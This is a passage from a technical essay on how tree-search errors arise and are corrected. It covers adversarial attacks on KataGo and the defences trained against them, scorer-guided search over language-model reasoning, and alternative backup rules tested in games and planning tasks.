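The search may visit such lines very rarely. Suppose the capture takes three more attacking moves, the policy head gives each a prior of 2%, and the network scores all positions before the capture alike. PUCT then divides the visits at each position roughly in proportion to the priors, so only about one visit in 125,000 follows all three moves, even if KataGo's replies in between make no difference. A fourth attacking move would reduce this to about one in 6.25 million. Once a visit reaches the capture, the search favours that line on the attacker's turns, and the correction starts to spread up the tree.

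The priors in this example are invented. Wang and colleagues didn't report which leaves KataGo's search visited or how strongly the errors at those leaves were correlated, so the averaging explanation is inferred from the network's scores and KataGo's moves. The policy head could be as much a cause as the value head if it gave the capturing moves low priors.

In 25 games that KataGo lost with about 1,600 visits per move, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 games that it lost with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The second group of games came from a later version of the attacker, which had trained against larger searches and had probably learned to set deeper traps. The search can fail even when the capture is close. In one position, the capture was only three moves away, but KataGo chose a losing move with 1 million visits and found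 the right one with 2.5 million.

It is less clear why the network scores the ring as safe. Wu hypothesizes that information about liberties travels around the ring from layer to layer, and that the network can't detect when this information has returned to its starting point, so it would count the same liberties several times. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity for intact and broken rings and found the clearest difference in a few channels of the 26th layer. This shows where the network processes the two cases differently, but it doesn't test Wu's hypothesis.

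### How much search a decisive position needs

The attacker's falling win rates in the table don't prove that search improves KataGo's judgement, because more search also makes KataGo harder to predict and might lead it to form fewer rings. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo lost and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. When they searched these positions with larger budgets, KataGo's first choice was a winning move in two of the ten with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000.

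Search therefore corrects this error, but slowly. The decisions generally improved with more visits, so this is not lookahead pathology. They got worse in only one position, where KataGo chose the right move with 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one with 100,000 and the right one again with 250,000.

More search does not correct the error in some harder positions. Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move and searched the last winnable position of each with 1 billion visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. These positions are not typical, since they come only from games that KataGo had lost despite a very large search.

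The attacker's own mistakes also lower its win rate. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with 1 million visits, five of them by blundering in a winning position. Its predictions of KataGo's moves did not account for search. When Wang and colleagues let it simulate some of KataGo's search in these five positions, it found the right move in all of them, sometimes with as few as 10 simulated visits. Some of KataGo's apparent gain from a larger search budget therefore comes from the attacker's poor predictions, and a better attacker would probably win more than 82% of these games.

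### Positions with meaningless stones

A different kind of attack changes the position without playing a game. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that shouldn't affect the result. They checked this with a KataGo search of 800 simulations, the examiner. Each added stone had to be worth about as much as a pass, and the examiner's estimate of the winning chances could change by at most 10 percentage points. An attack on KataGo's move succeeded if the new choice lowered the examiner's estimate by at least 50 points, and an attack on its value estimate succeeded if that estimate was wrong by at least 50 points.

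Lan and colleagues ran the attacks on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games and counted a game as a success if they found at least one suitable position in it. The table gives the success rates with up to two added stones.

| KataGo's simulations | Wrong move | Wrong value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 68% | 58% |

The paper's abstract gives 58% for losing moves at 50 simulations, but its results list that figure under value estimates. With a single added stone, the success rate for moves at 50 simulations was only 21%. Amateur players checked a sample of the examples. They could confirm that the chosen move was wrong in all the cases without search but in only 70% of those with search, so the errors that remain after a search are apparently less obvious.

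At least one of these failures had more to do with the policy head than with averaging. In that position, two added stones led KataGo to save four of its own stones instead of capturing a large group. The capturing move had such a low prior that the search never tried it in 50 simulations.

The network's input includes the most recent moves, and Lan and colleagues found that it relies heavily on the last one. They averaged the policy head's output for a position with its output for the same position reached in a different order of moves. For the network without search, this lowered the success rate of attacks that add one stone from 84% to 58%, and of attacks that add two from 100% to 89%.

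Wang and colleagues object that such positions are unrealistic. The added stones appear in the move history, so the network receives a record in which KataGo has just chosen a poor move. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would also have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues object to the passing attack because it depends on a scoring rule that counts dead stones nobody has captured. That objection doesn't apply to the circular attack, in which the attacker captures the stones.

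### Training KataGo against the attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's training started 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a circular attack was already under way. Five months later, the original attacker won none of its 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games with 100,000 visits, still by capturing a ring of stones.

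Tseng and colleagues repeated this test on KataGo networks with more than twice as much of the special training. They also tried a second defence, which ran for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest in self-play, and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. The table shows how well new attackers did against the defended networks.

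| Defended network | Attacker | Win rate, smaller budget | Win rate, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Circular attack | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Attacker that leaves many stones open to capture | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
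| After nine rounds | Attacker that begins by passing | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

More search lowered every attacker's win rate and almost completely stopped the last two. But Tseng and colleagues could not predict which attackers would remain effective. None of the five had trained against a defended network using more than 512 visits, yet three still won between 27% and 56% of their games when it used 65,536. KataGo also needed more extra search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat a copy of itself with a fixed search budget.

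Another attack, which doesn't use a ring, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network with 512 visits. The attacker leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a dead group of the attacker's stones becomes alive again. This attack becomes much less effective above about 1,000 visits.

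Tseng and colleagues suggest that search exposes this trap more easily because the damage always appears after the same small number of moves. The trap works only if KataGo searches that part of the board enough to rate the bad move highly, but not enough to find the consequence. In a circular attack, the attacker can delay the capture much longer. This explanation is consistent with the passing attack's failure at 32 visits, and it suggests that the distance to a clear result matters more than the size of the value error.

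Training reliably stopped the attacks that KataGo had already faced. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to the training data. By May, the win rate of the first attacker in the table had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the attacker that exploits the two-stone gift won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The attack using the larger ring then defeated this improved network. In the nine rounds, each new KataGo also usually beat all the earlier attackers when it searched at least 16 visits. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited how many kinds of attack KataGo could learn from. The defence also made KataGo about 107 Elo points weaker in ordinary play at 4,096 visits.

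Most of these attackers found variants of a single weakness. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, a KataGo developer notes that the attack with many stones open to capture still targets a circular group. A human player would find the variants equally easy to defend against. The trained networks learned to handle particular ring shapes without learning the general rule.

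One possible cause was KataGo's convolutional network, whose layers combine information from neighbouring points and so might handle a large ring badly. A reply in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* reports that networks with layers covering larger areas didn't help, but they had trained on old KataGo games.

Tseng and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether convolution causes the weakness. They trained a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, only on its own self-play games. With 65,536 visits per move, it played at about the level of a top professional but lost 78% of its games to a retrained circular attacker. With 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to Wang and colleagues' original attacker, which had never trained against it. The transformer was vulnerable from early in its training, and further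 training made it stronger in normal games without reducing the weakness. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. That same month, KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. Their results therefore don't show how well KataGo's networks from 2025 and 2026 resist a newly trained attacker. Even if these networks resist the published attacks, they may still lose to new ones, as the earlier defended networks did after resisting the attacks they had trained on.

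## Tree search over language-model reasoning

A language model writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Tree search lets a program try several continuations before choosing one. The root is the problem, each node is a partial solution, and a move adds the next step, usually a line or a paragraph. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives AlphaZero's PUCT rule, with the language model's probability of writing a step as the prior.

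A learned scorer takes the place of the value network. An outcome value model estimates the chance that the language model will reach the correct answer from a partial solution. It is trained much like AlphaZero's value head. The language model writes many solutions to problems with known answers, and each solution is labeled with its final result. A process reward model instead estimates whether each step is correct. The two models can both be right and still disagree, because a partial solution may contain no mistakes but lead to a calculation that the language model usually gets wrong. Some programs skip the separate scorer and use the language model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to the tokens it wrote.

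### What differs from a board game

In chess, the search can consider every legal move, but in text it can choose only among the few next steps that the language model samples. Many of these are nearly the same. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, compared continuations of the same partial solution on GSM8K, a dataset of school-level word problems. Most pairs had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. A scorer will probably make the same mistake on near-identical texts, so averaging their scores corrects very little.

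Rewording also misdirects UCT's exploration bonus. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a search that had tried one substitution eight times and the same substitution in different words once. UCT gave the reworded version as large a bonus as a different approach that had also been tried once. The authors prove, in a simplified setting, that if every inferior approach appears as m equivalent moves, the reward lost to inferior moves is eventually m times as large as it would be if equivalent moves shared a visit count.

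Language-model reasoning also has no opponent, as *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out, so a search needs only one good line and doesn't have to refute any replies. But nothing offsets the inflation that comes from picking high scores, whereas in a two-player game the opponent's choices offset part of it.

The scorer usually learns from samples of one language model, and a search can reach steps unlike any of them. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, found that process reward models score such unfamiliar paths unreliably. A chess search corrects some such errors when it reaches checkmate, where the result is exact. A search over text often has no exact result to check scores against before the final answer, and outside training the program usually doesn't know the correct answer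 either.

### Guided search against repeated sampling

The simplest alternative to search is repeated sampling, in which the language model writes N complete solutions independently. Best-of-N adds a scorer that picks one of them. Beam search applies the scorer during generation. It repeatedly extends several partial solutions by one step, keeps the b highest-scored results and permanently discards the rest. MCTS can return to a partial solution it has rarely explored, so it doesn't necessarily share beam search's failures.

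*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared beam search with best-of-N at budgets of up to 256 generated solutions. On easy problems, beam search showed signs of overfitting the scorer as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. Beam search was consistently better than best-of-N on problems of medium difficulty.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They used two language models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points with one solution, but was behind with 16 and trailed by about 5 points with 32. On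 MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by an outcome value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The table gives the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH. In the last row, the training problems excluded Level 5, the hardest level.

| Problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
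|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | -3.1 | +8.5 | -11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | -15.6 | +12.1 | -42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | -23.9 | +2.5 | -37.8 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | -32.8 | +5.0 | -39.1 |

Search did worst here on hard problems, whereas Snell and colleagues saw overfitting on easy ones, probably because the two studies measured different things. Best-of-N returns one answer, and on an easy problem most samples are already right, so using a scorer to choose among them helps little and can hurt. Coverage counts any correct solution, and on a hard problem 32 independent attempts may include a lucky success that a search would have discarded early.

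Methods that produce the same number of finished solutions can also use different amounts of computation. Yu and colleagues' beam search generated eight candidate steps for each one it kept, so at 32 solutions it had written far more text than the method that outperformed it.

### How often search discards a correct path

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They called a partial solution valid if the language model completed it correctly at least once in 4 attempts on GSM8K or 16 on MATH. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems, the search had generated valid partial solutions at some step and then discarded all of them. The rest occurred because the language model produced no valid candidates.

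This definition of valid is broad enough to include partial solutions that usually fail. A partial solution with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. An outcome value model that scored it at 0.05 would be exactly right, but discarding it would still count as the scorer's failure.

But another test suggests that the rankings were poor. Yu and colleagues replaced the choice of the eight highest-scored candidates with a random draw that only slightly favoured high scores. At their highest setting, a candidate scored at 1 was about 11% more likely to be drawn than one scored at 0. The random draw kept at least one valid path more often than the strict ranking did, by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on problem levels left out of training. A plausible reason is that the eight highest-scored candidates are often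 variants of each other, so one misjudgement affects all of them. They tested one selection at a time, so the result doesn't show that nearly random choices would work throughout a solution.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025), the same three researchers then trained value models that also estimate their own uncertainty. On GSM8K with 16 solutions, this raised coverage from 85.8% with an ordinary value model to 90.5%.

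Later attempts to use uncertainty have had conflicting results. Song and colleagues report that estimating the scorer's uncertainty and shifting the search budget accordingly reduces the harm from unfamiliar steps. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, presented at a 2026 conference, describes a separate model trained to predict when a process reward model is unreliable. This uncertainty model worked well on familiar data, but the resulting search only matched beam search on ordinary language models. On models trained to write long chains of reasoning, the search did worse as the budget grew. The paper suggests that the uncertainty model fails on the same unfamiliar steps as the scorer it is supposed to correct.

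### Noise or a misleading score

Dalal and Hallak, who had tested exhaustive search on Atari agents, applied a similar analysis to text. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, consider one correct candidate whose true quality is Δ above that of all the others, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in every score. The highest-scored wrong candidate benefits from the optimizer's curse, and its expected score overtakes that of the correct one at about

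n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

candidates. This is about 3 candidates if Δ = σ, 8 if Δ = 2σ and 91 if Δ = 3σ, so a slightly better scorer allows a much wider search.

A test of the idea used beam search, with widths from one to four, on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. Only the scorer changed. It was either a process reward model or perplexity, which is higher when the language model assigns a lower probability to its own text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

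| Language model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Mistral answered one biology question correctly without search, but the search discarded the correct path because it scored 0.009 lower. The two best scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of the 2,770 selections in biology.

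The comparison is good evidence that a better scorer makes search more useful, but weaker evidence for the formula. The two drops under perplexity are at most about one and a half times their standard errors, and independent noise in the scores wouldn't cause them. If each candidate is equally likely to be correct, and correct ones score higher on average with the same normal noise, the top-scored candidate is correct more often than a random one, however large σ is. Adding candidates makes it more likely to be correct, even though its score is inflated. If the drops are real, perplexity probably favoured wrong steps systematically, for example because text stating a common misconception can be fluent.

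*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accuracy fell steadily as beam width increased for two of three groups of language models. For the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B, it dropped sharply beyond a width of two.

### Results for MCTS itself

Zhang and colleagues compared MCTS with direct sampling on five sets of competition problems. Their search completes each partial solution, scores the finished solution +1 if its answer is currently the most common in the tree and -1 otherwise, and averages these scores up the tree. It has no learned scorer for partial solutions. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

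| Language model | Training | Direct sampling | MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Imitation of example solutions | 10.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning added | 21.6 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation of example solutions | 30.5 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning added | 52.0 | 59.7 |

Search lowered the accuracy of the imitation-trained Qwen3-4B on four of the five sets. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why. A wrong answer may have become the most common one early on, so that the search rewarded the lines leading to it and produced more solutions with that answer. The gains in the other rows may also overstate the benefit of the tree, because MCTS draws on agreement between many solutions and the main results don't include a plain majority vote over direct samples. In the same kind of comparison on seven question-answering benchmarks, average accuracy differed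 by less than one point.

Huang and colleagues ran MCTS and beam search with the same scorers. With a process reward model and Llama-3.1-8B, MCTS scored 63.0% on 500 MATH problems and beam search scored 59.3%. With the larger Qwen3-32B, MCTS scored lower than beam search, at 84.0% against 86.3% on MATH and 16.0% against 33.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. It also used 66,000 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 36,000 for beam search. The process reward model was itself a retrained Llama-3.1-8B, so it may have scored Qwen's steps less accurately. When Qwen's own confidence replaced it, the AIME gap narrowed to about two of the 30 problems (26.7% against 33.3%). These results contradict the general claim in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) that MCTS is more accurate than beam search and best-of-N.

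In code generation, *RPM-MCTS* (2025) tested several tree searches with the language model Qwen3-235B and found that performance improved with more search at first, then levelled off rather than declining. One of them, SRA-MCTS, tended to stop too early because the language model scored its own work too highly, so the experimenters had to disable its stopping rule.

Some programs search over complete solutions, and each move revises the previous attempt. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes one in which the language model grades each of its solutions several times from -100 to 100, and the score combines the lowest grade with the average. Repeated grading can't remove a misjudgement that the model makes every time.

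*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists a scorer accuracy of at least 90% as a requirement for tree search. A single threshold is at best a rule of thumb. If a search had to make ten independent choices in a row, each with a 90% chance of being right, it would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. But MCTS can go back to a line it had passed over after a bad choice, and many problems have more than one correct path.

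### Search as a source of training signals

Guided search can help when the value model is trained on enough suitable data. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model on 2.5 million reasoning traces and used it to choose between blocks of text written by DeepSeek models. Their search did better than majority voting and best-of-N.

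Search can also be useful during the language model's training. Training problems have known answers, so a program can check every finished solution. *PROPA* (2025), which trains models to reason about images, runs MCTS with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. It then uses the average reward below each step as that step's training reward, so nobody has to label individual steps. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on written-out searches, including dead ends, so that a model learns to search within a single response.

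*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) used MCTS in the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only on problems that the model solved in fewer than a quarter of its attempts. The trained model averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, a record for its size at the time, and needed 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than extended training without search. The method also stored correct solutions for reuse and concentrated on hard problems, so tree search may not account for all of the improvement.

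Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they trained with standard MCTS and then tested without search. Qwen2.5-7B reached 22.3% accuracy, compared with 21.6% under ordinary reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-4B reached 53.3%, compared with 52.0%.

### What exact checking can and can't correct

*DeepSearch* also shows that checking every final answer still leaves error in the values of intermediate steps. A correct finished solution gets +1 and a wrong or incomplete one gets -1. Each earlier step receives a share of that score that grows with depth, so in a correct ten-step solution the second step gains 0.2 and the ninth 0.9. Once a step has led to a correct solution, later failures through it no longer lower its total. These rules are reasonable guesses, but they can still credit a pointless or even mistaken step if the final answer is right.

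A proof assistant, such as Lean, is stricter because it checks every step of a formal proof. AlphaProof, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives as an example of MCTS for reasoning, searches for such proofs. When a complete proof passes the check, its value has no error, and a longer search can't make an invalid proof pass.

However, the checker doesn't measure how close an unfinished proof is to completion. A step can be logically valid without helping to complete the proof. If the value network overrates such a step, the search wastes visits below it, and if it underrates the right step, the search may never finish the proof. Errors in the value estimates for unfinished nodes can therefore make the program miss proofs it could have found, but they don't make it accept false ones.

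Exact checking also makes repeated sampling more competitive with guided search. The checker can pick out a single correct solution among thousands, so coverage becomes the success rate, as Yu and colleagues note for theorem proving and code generation. A guided search that discards the only workable path would then lose to independent attempts, even if its average solution were better. Yu and colleagues' experiments used problems with short final answers, so they don't show at what budget this would happen with formal proofs.

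## Changed search rules and how they tested

Most searches can't check their scores exactly, so researchers have changed how the search combines scores, how it treats questionable ones, and how self-play trains the network that produces them. Some of these changes reduce random error. Others target selection-driven error, the overrating that builds up because a search visits high-scoring lines more often. Very few address shared error.

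### Backups between the average and the maximum

Coulom's Mix rule combined the average with the value of the most-searched move. Dam and colleagues use a power mean instead, which has a single setting, p. If the moves from a position have values xᵢ and received shares wᵢ of the visits, the value of the position is

(Σ wᵢ xᵢ^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. In the earlier case of 100 continuations with one visit each, 99 scored at 0.1 and one at 0.9, the result is 0.11 for p = 1, 0.13 for p = 2, 0.29 for p = 4 and 0.67 for p = 16. A higher p gives the 0.9 score more influence, which passes more of the error up the tree if the score is a mistake and lets the search react to it sooner if it is correct.

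The formula needs values that are zero or more. A program with scores from -1 to 1 can add 1 to each score, take the power mean and subtract 1, but this changes the result. In the example, p = 4 then gives 0.12 instead of 0.29, so the same p can have very different effects in two programs.

Dam and colleagues prove that UCT with this backup eventually finds the best move for any finite p. Their bound on the bias after n simulations is proportional to (log(n)/n)^(1/p), so it shrinks much more slowly when p is large. At 10,000 simulations, this factor is 0.0009 for p = 1 and 0.17 for p = 4.

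They tested the rule on planning problems without a value network. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a slippery grid and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. At 262,144 simulations per step, the agent reached the goal in 81% of runs with p = 2.2, and in 69% with either the average or the maximum. The next table gives scores in Pocman, a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only its surroundings. The last column is for softmax backup.

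| Simulations | Average | Power mean, p = 10 | Maximum | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 14.8 | 54.1 |
| 4,096 | 33.5 | 35.3 | 14.9 | 55.4 |
| 16,384 | 33.4 | 44.1 | 14.3 | 53.9 |
| 65,536 | 32.4 | 53.3 | 15.0 | 51.0 |

The maximum did worst and gained nothing from 64 times as much search. The power mean was no better than the average at first but kept improving. But Dam and colleagues raised the exponent p until performance began to drop, and the best value ranged from 2.2 in FrozenLake to 100 or more in a problem about a robot collecting rocks. Anyone using the rule on a new problem would have to find p again. The tests also provide little evidence about shared error.

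### Softmax backup

Softmax backup gives a position the value

τ log Σ exp(xᵢ/τ),

where the temperature τ controls how much the lower-valued moves contribute. The visit counts drop out. Although people often describe softmax as a compromise between the average and the maximum, this version is never below the maximum. Two moves worth 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.53 at τ = 0.1, and ten moves worth 0.5 each give 0.73. It therefore overrates positions with many good moves even when every score is exact, by up to τ log A with A moves. A variant weights each move by its probability in the previous policy, which brings the second result back to 0.5 if the weights are equal.

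Dam and colleagues tested these rules on 22 Atari games, with a pretrained Q-network as the evaluator and 512 simulations per move. They counted the games in which each method had the highest average score or one not significantly below it. Ordinary PUCT met this standard in 6 games, a maximum backup in 7, softmax in 17 and the weighted variant in 16. A third variant, which gives clearly inferior moves a probability of zero, met it in all 22. In Frostbite, where exhaustive search had badly hurt a trained agent's play, PUCT scored 1,244, the maximum backup 1,332 and softmax 2,388.

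This can't all be credited to the backup rule, because the softmax methods also pick moves during the search by sampling from a softmax of the values instead of using the PUCT formula, and Dam and colleagues tuned the temperature for each method. The comparison between PUCT and the maximum backup is more informative about backups. The maximum backup had the higher average in 11 of the 22 games, and PUCT had the higher average in the other 11.

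### Chess and Crazyhouse

Truong (2023), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search-Minimax Hybrid in AlphaZero*, tested several backups in an AlphaZero-style program. The games were chess and Crazyhouse, a chess variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. Besides the maximum and the power mean, Truong tried implicit minimax backup, which keeps two values for each move. One is the usual average Q, and the other, v, comes from minimax over the evaluations in the tree below. The search selects moves using

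(1 − α)Q + αv

in place of Q.

The table gives each rule's Elo difference from the standard average at the same number of nodes per move, with α = 0.5 and p = 4. Most margins of error are between 15 and 25 points.

| Nodes | Chess, maximum | Chess, implicit minimax | Chess, power mean | Crazyhouse, maximum | Crazyhouse, implicit minimax | Crazyhouse, power mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +40 | +60 | +43 | -11 | +39 | +31 |
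| 200 | -10 | +56 | +42 | -74 | +37 | +65 |
| 400 | -130 | +10 | +25 | -168 | +14 | +43 |
| 800 | -218 | +5 | +6 | -213 | +13 | +31 |
| 1,600 | -249 | -36 | -16 | -272 | +4 | +23 |
| 3,200 | not tested | not tested | -37 | not tested | not tested | +14 |

The maximum won only in chess at 100 nodes and lost heavily from 400 nodes on. The two mixtures beat the average in small searches, and then the advantage faded or reversed. Higher values of α made the pattern more extreme. In chess, α = 0.8 gained 72 points at 100 nodes and lost 117 at 1,600. (The thesis's text and its table disagree on exactly which weights produced the 72 points.)

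A likely explanation is that inferior moves distort the average most in a small search, while the maximum selects larger errors as the search adds more scores. Truong adds that under max backup, a line keeps getting visits as long as its value stays highest, which can leave critical alternatives unexplored. These explanations are uncertain because the thesis measured playing strength, not the accuracy of the values.

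In chess, the power mean with p = 1.5 lost to the ordinary average at every node count, by 14 to 51 points, even though the two are almost the same with shifted values. Truong suspects rounding errors in the calculation, so some of the power mean's loss in long chess searches may come from the implementation. Crazyhouse is probably the fairer test, and there p = 1.5 did about as well as the average or slightly better.

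Coulom's results suggested using the average at first and the maximum once a node has enough visits. Truong tried switching after 700 to 1,100 visits. At 3,600 nodes, the switch lost 43 to 88 points in chess and 20 to 73 in Crazyhouse, and later switches did less harm. Truong may have switched too early, since Coulom's maximum became more accurate than the average only after 32,768 simulations. Combining the power mean with a later switch to the average or the maximum also gave no reliable gain.

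### Adding a second evaluation

Truong also changed which values are backed up. In one test, the program ran a short minimax search from each new leaf, using the same network, and backed up the result instead of the leaf's own score. At 100 nodes, a two-ply search gained 83 Elo points in chess and 123 in Crazyhouse, with error margins of about 40. But a two-ply search can require hundreds of network evaluations for one leaf, and the Elo comparison did not count run time. The quality of the evaluator mattered far more than the extra two plies, since the program lost 365 points in chess when Truong used Stockfish's handwritten evaluation for these short searches.

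Another test combined the network's scores with Stockfish's. Once a position had 100 visits, the program added the result of a short Stockfish search to the average, with the weight of 10 visits. The Elo difference in chess stayed between -8 and +16 points at budgets from 200 to 3,200 nodes, which is within the margins of error.

This null result is disappointing because a second evaluator with different mistakes is one of the few things that could correct an error shared by a whole subtree. But Stockfish's score counted for only 10 visits in 110, too few to correct much of such an error. If the network overrated every position in the subtree by 0.90 and Stockfish's score was correct, the error would fall only to 0.82, and later visits would push it back up. A larger weight would give more influence to an evaluator that is usually worse than the network.

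### Carrying uncertainty up the tree

The standard search treats scores for familiar and unfamiliar positions alike. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) gives each leaf a second number, which estimates its epistemic uncertainty, meaning how uncertain its value is because of limited training data. This differs from the uncertainty of a dice roll, which more data would not remove.

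The search backs up each leaf's value and variance. Along a path, the variance is multiplied by the squared discount factor, γ², at each step, and a learned reward model adds its own variance. Each move then gets an uncertainty σ, the average of the standard deviations of everything backed up through it. Oren and colleagues do not assume that the errors are independent, because one network produced all the scores. If the standard deviations are all equal, σ stays the same however many leaves the search adds, which is correct if all the leaves have the same error.

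The selection rule replaces Q with Q + βσ and keeps the usual exploration bonus. Suppose one move has Q = 0.30 and σ = 0.05, and another has Q = 0.40 and σ = 0.25. With β = 1, they score 0.35 and 0.65, which favors the more uncertain move. With β = -1, they score 0.25 and 0.15, which favors the less uncertain one.

A positive β makes sense in training, where the program loses one practice game if an uncertain move turns out badly, and its network learns from the result. A match has no such benefit, and a high score is most likely to be wrong when the move is uncertain, so a penalty for uncertainty is more suitable.

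Oren and colleagues tested the bonus in two settings where rewards are very rare. In the first, AlphaZero had to write code in Subleq, a language with a single instruction, and received a reward only for a correct program. The harder task was to write a program that outputs its input unchanged. The shortest known solution has six parts with 16 options each, or about 17 million combinations. AlphaZero with the bonus needed far fewer samples than ordinary AlphaZero to find a correct program. Measuring novelty by how often AlphaZero had seen a particular input and output worked much better than counting complete states, because AlphaZero then looked for instructions that changed the output.

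The second setting, Deep Sea, is a grid with a reward in one corner and small penalties along the way. The chance of finding the reward by random moves roughly halves with each extra row. Ordinary AlphaZero succeeded in only one run, on the smallest grid, because its initial random data happened to contain a successful path. The full method, which passes uncertainty estimates through the search tree, learned much faster than a version of MuZero that used the estimates without passing them through the tree. That version solved a 40×40 grid in two of five runs and a 50×50 grid in none.

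Oren and colleagues turned the bonus off for evaluation games. They propose a negative β as a remedy for overestimation, but their main experiments do not test it. The closest evidence comes from the Atari search with its Bellman-error penalty and the robotics planner that used the minimum of ten value networks. Both improved on an unpenalised search, which gives some reason to expect a penalty to work here too. Oren and colleagues also suggest giving uncertain values less weight in training.

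### Errors the network is sure about

An uncertainty penalty helps only if the uncertainty is high where the error is large. Oren and colleagues' theory assumes that the errors in the learned values average out to zero. A network trained on thousands of similar positions with the same wrong label breaks this assumption. Its error on such positions is large, but any uncertainty measure based on familiarity will be low.

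KataGo's misjudgement of circular groups looks like this kind of error, since self-play had produced little evidence against it. Novelty is also hard to measure in Go, because almost every middle-game position is new. An exact count would flag all of these positions, while a measure that groups similar positions might put a doomed circular group together with the many that are safe. The penalty would therefore mainly reduce overrating caused by selection in unfamiliar positions, and would leave a confident shared error uncorrected.

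### Value targets taken from the search

Other changes try to improve the value network rather than the search. AlphaZero trains its value network on the results of games that include some deliberately random moves, so those results reflect weaker play than in the matches where the values will be used.

In *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers compare this target with three from the search tree. The first is the average value at the root, and the second is the average value of the most visited move. The third, their own greedy target, is the score of the position reached by following the most visited move at each level to the end of the tree.

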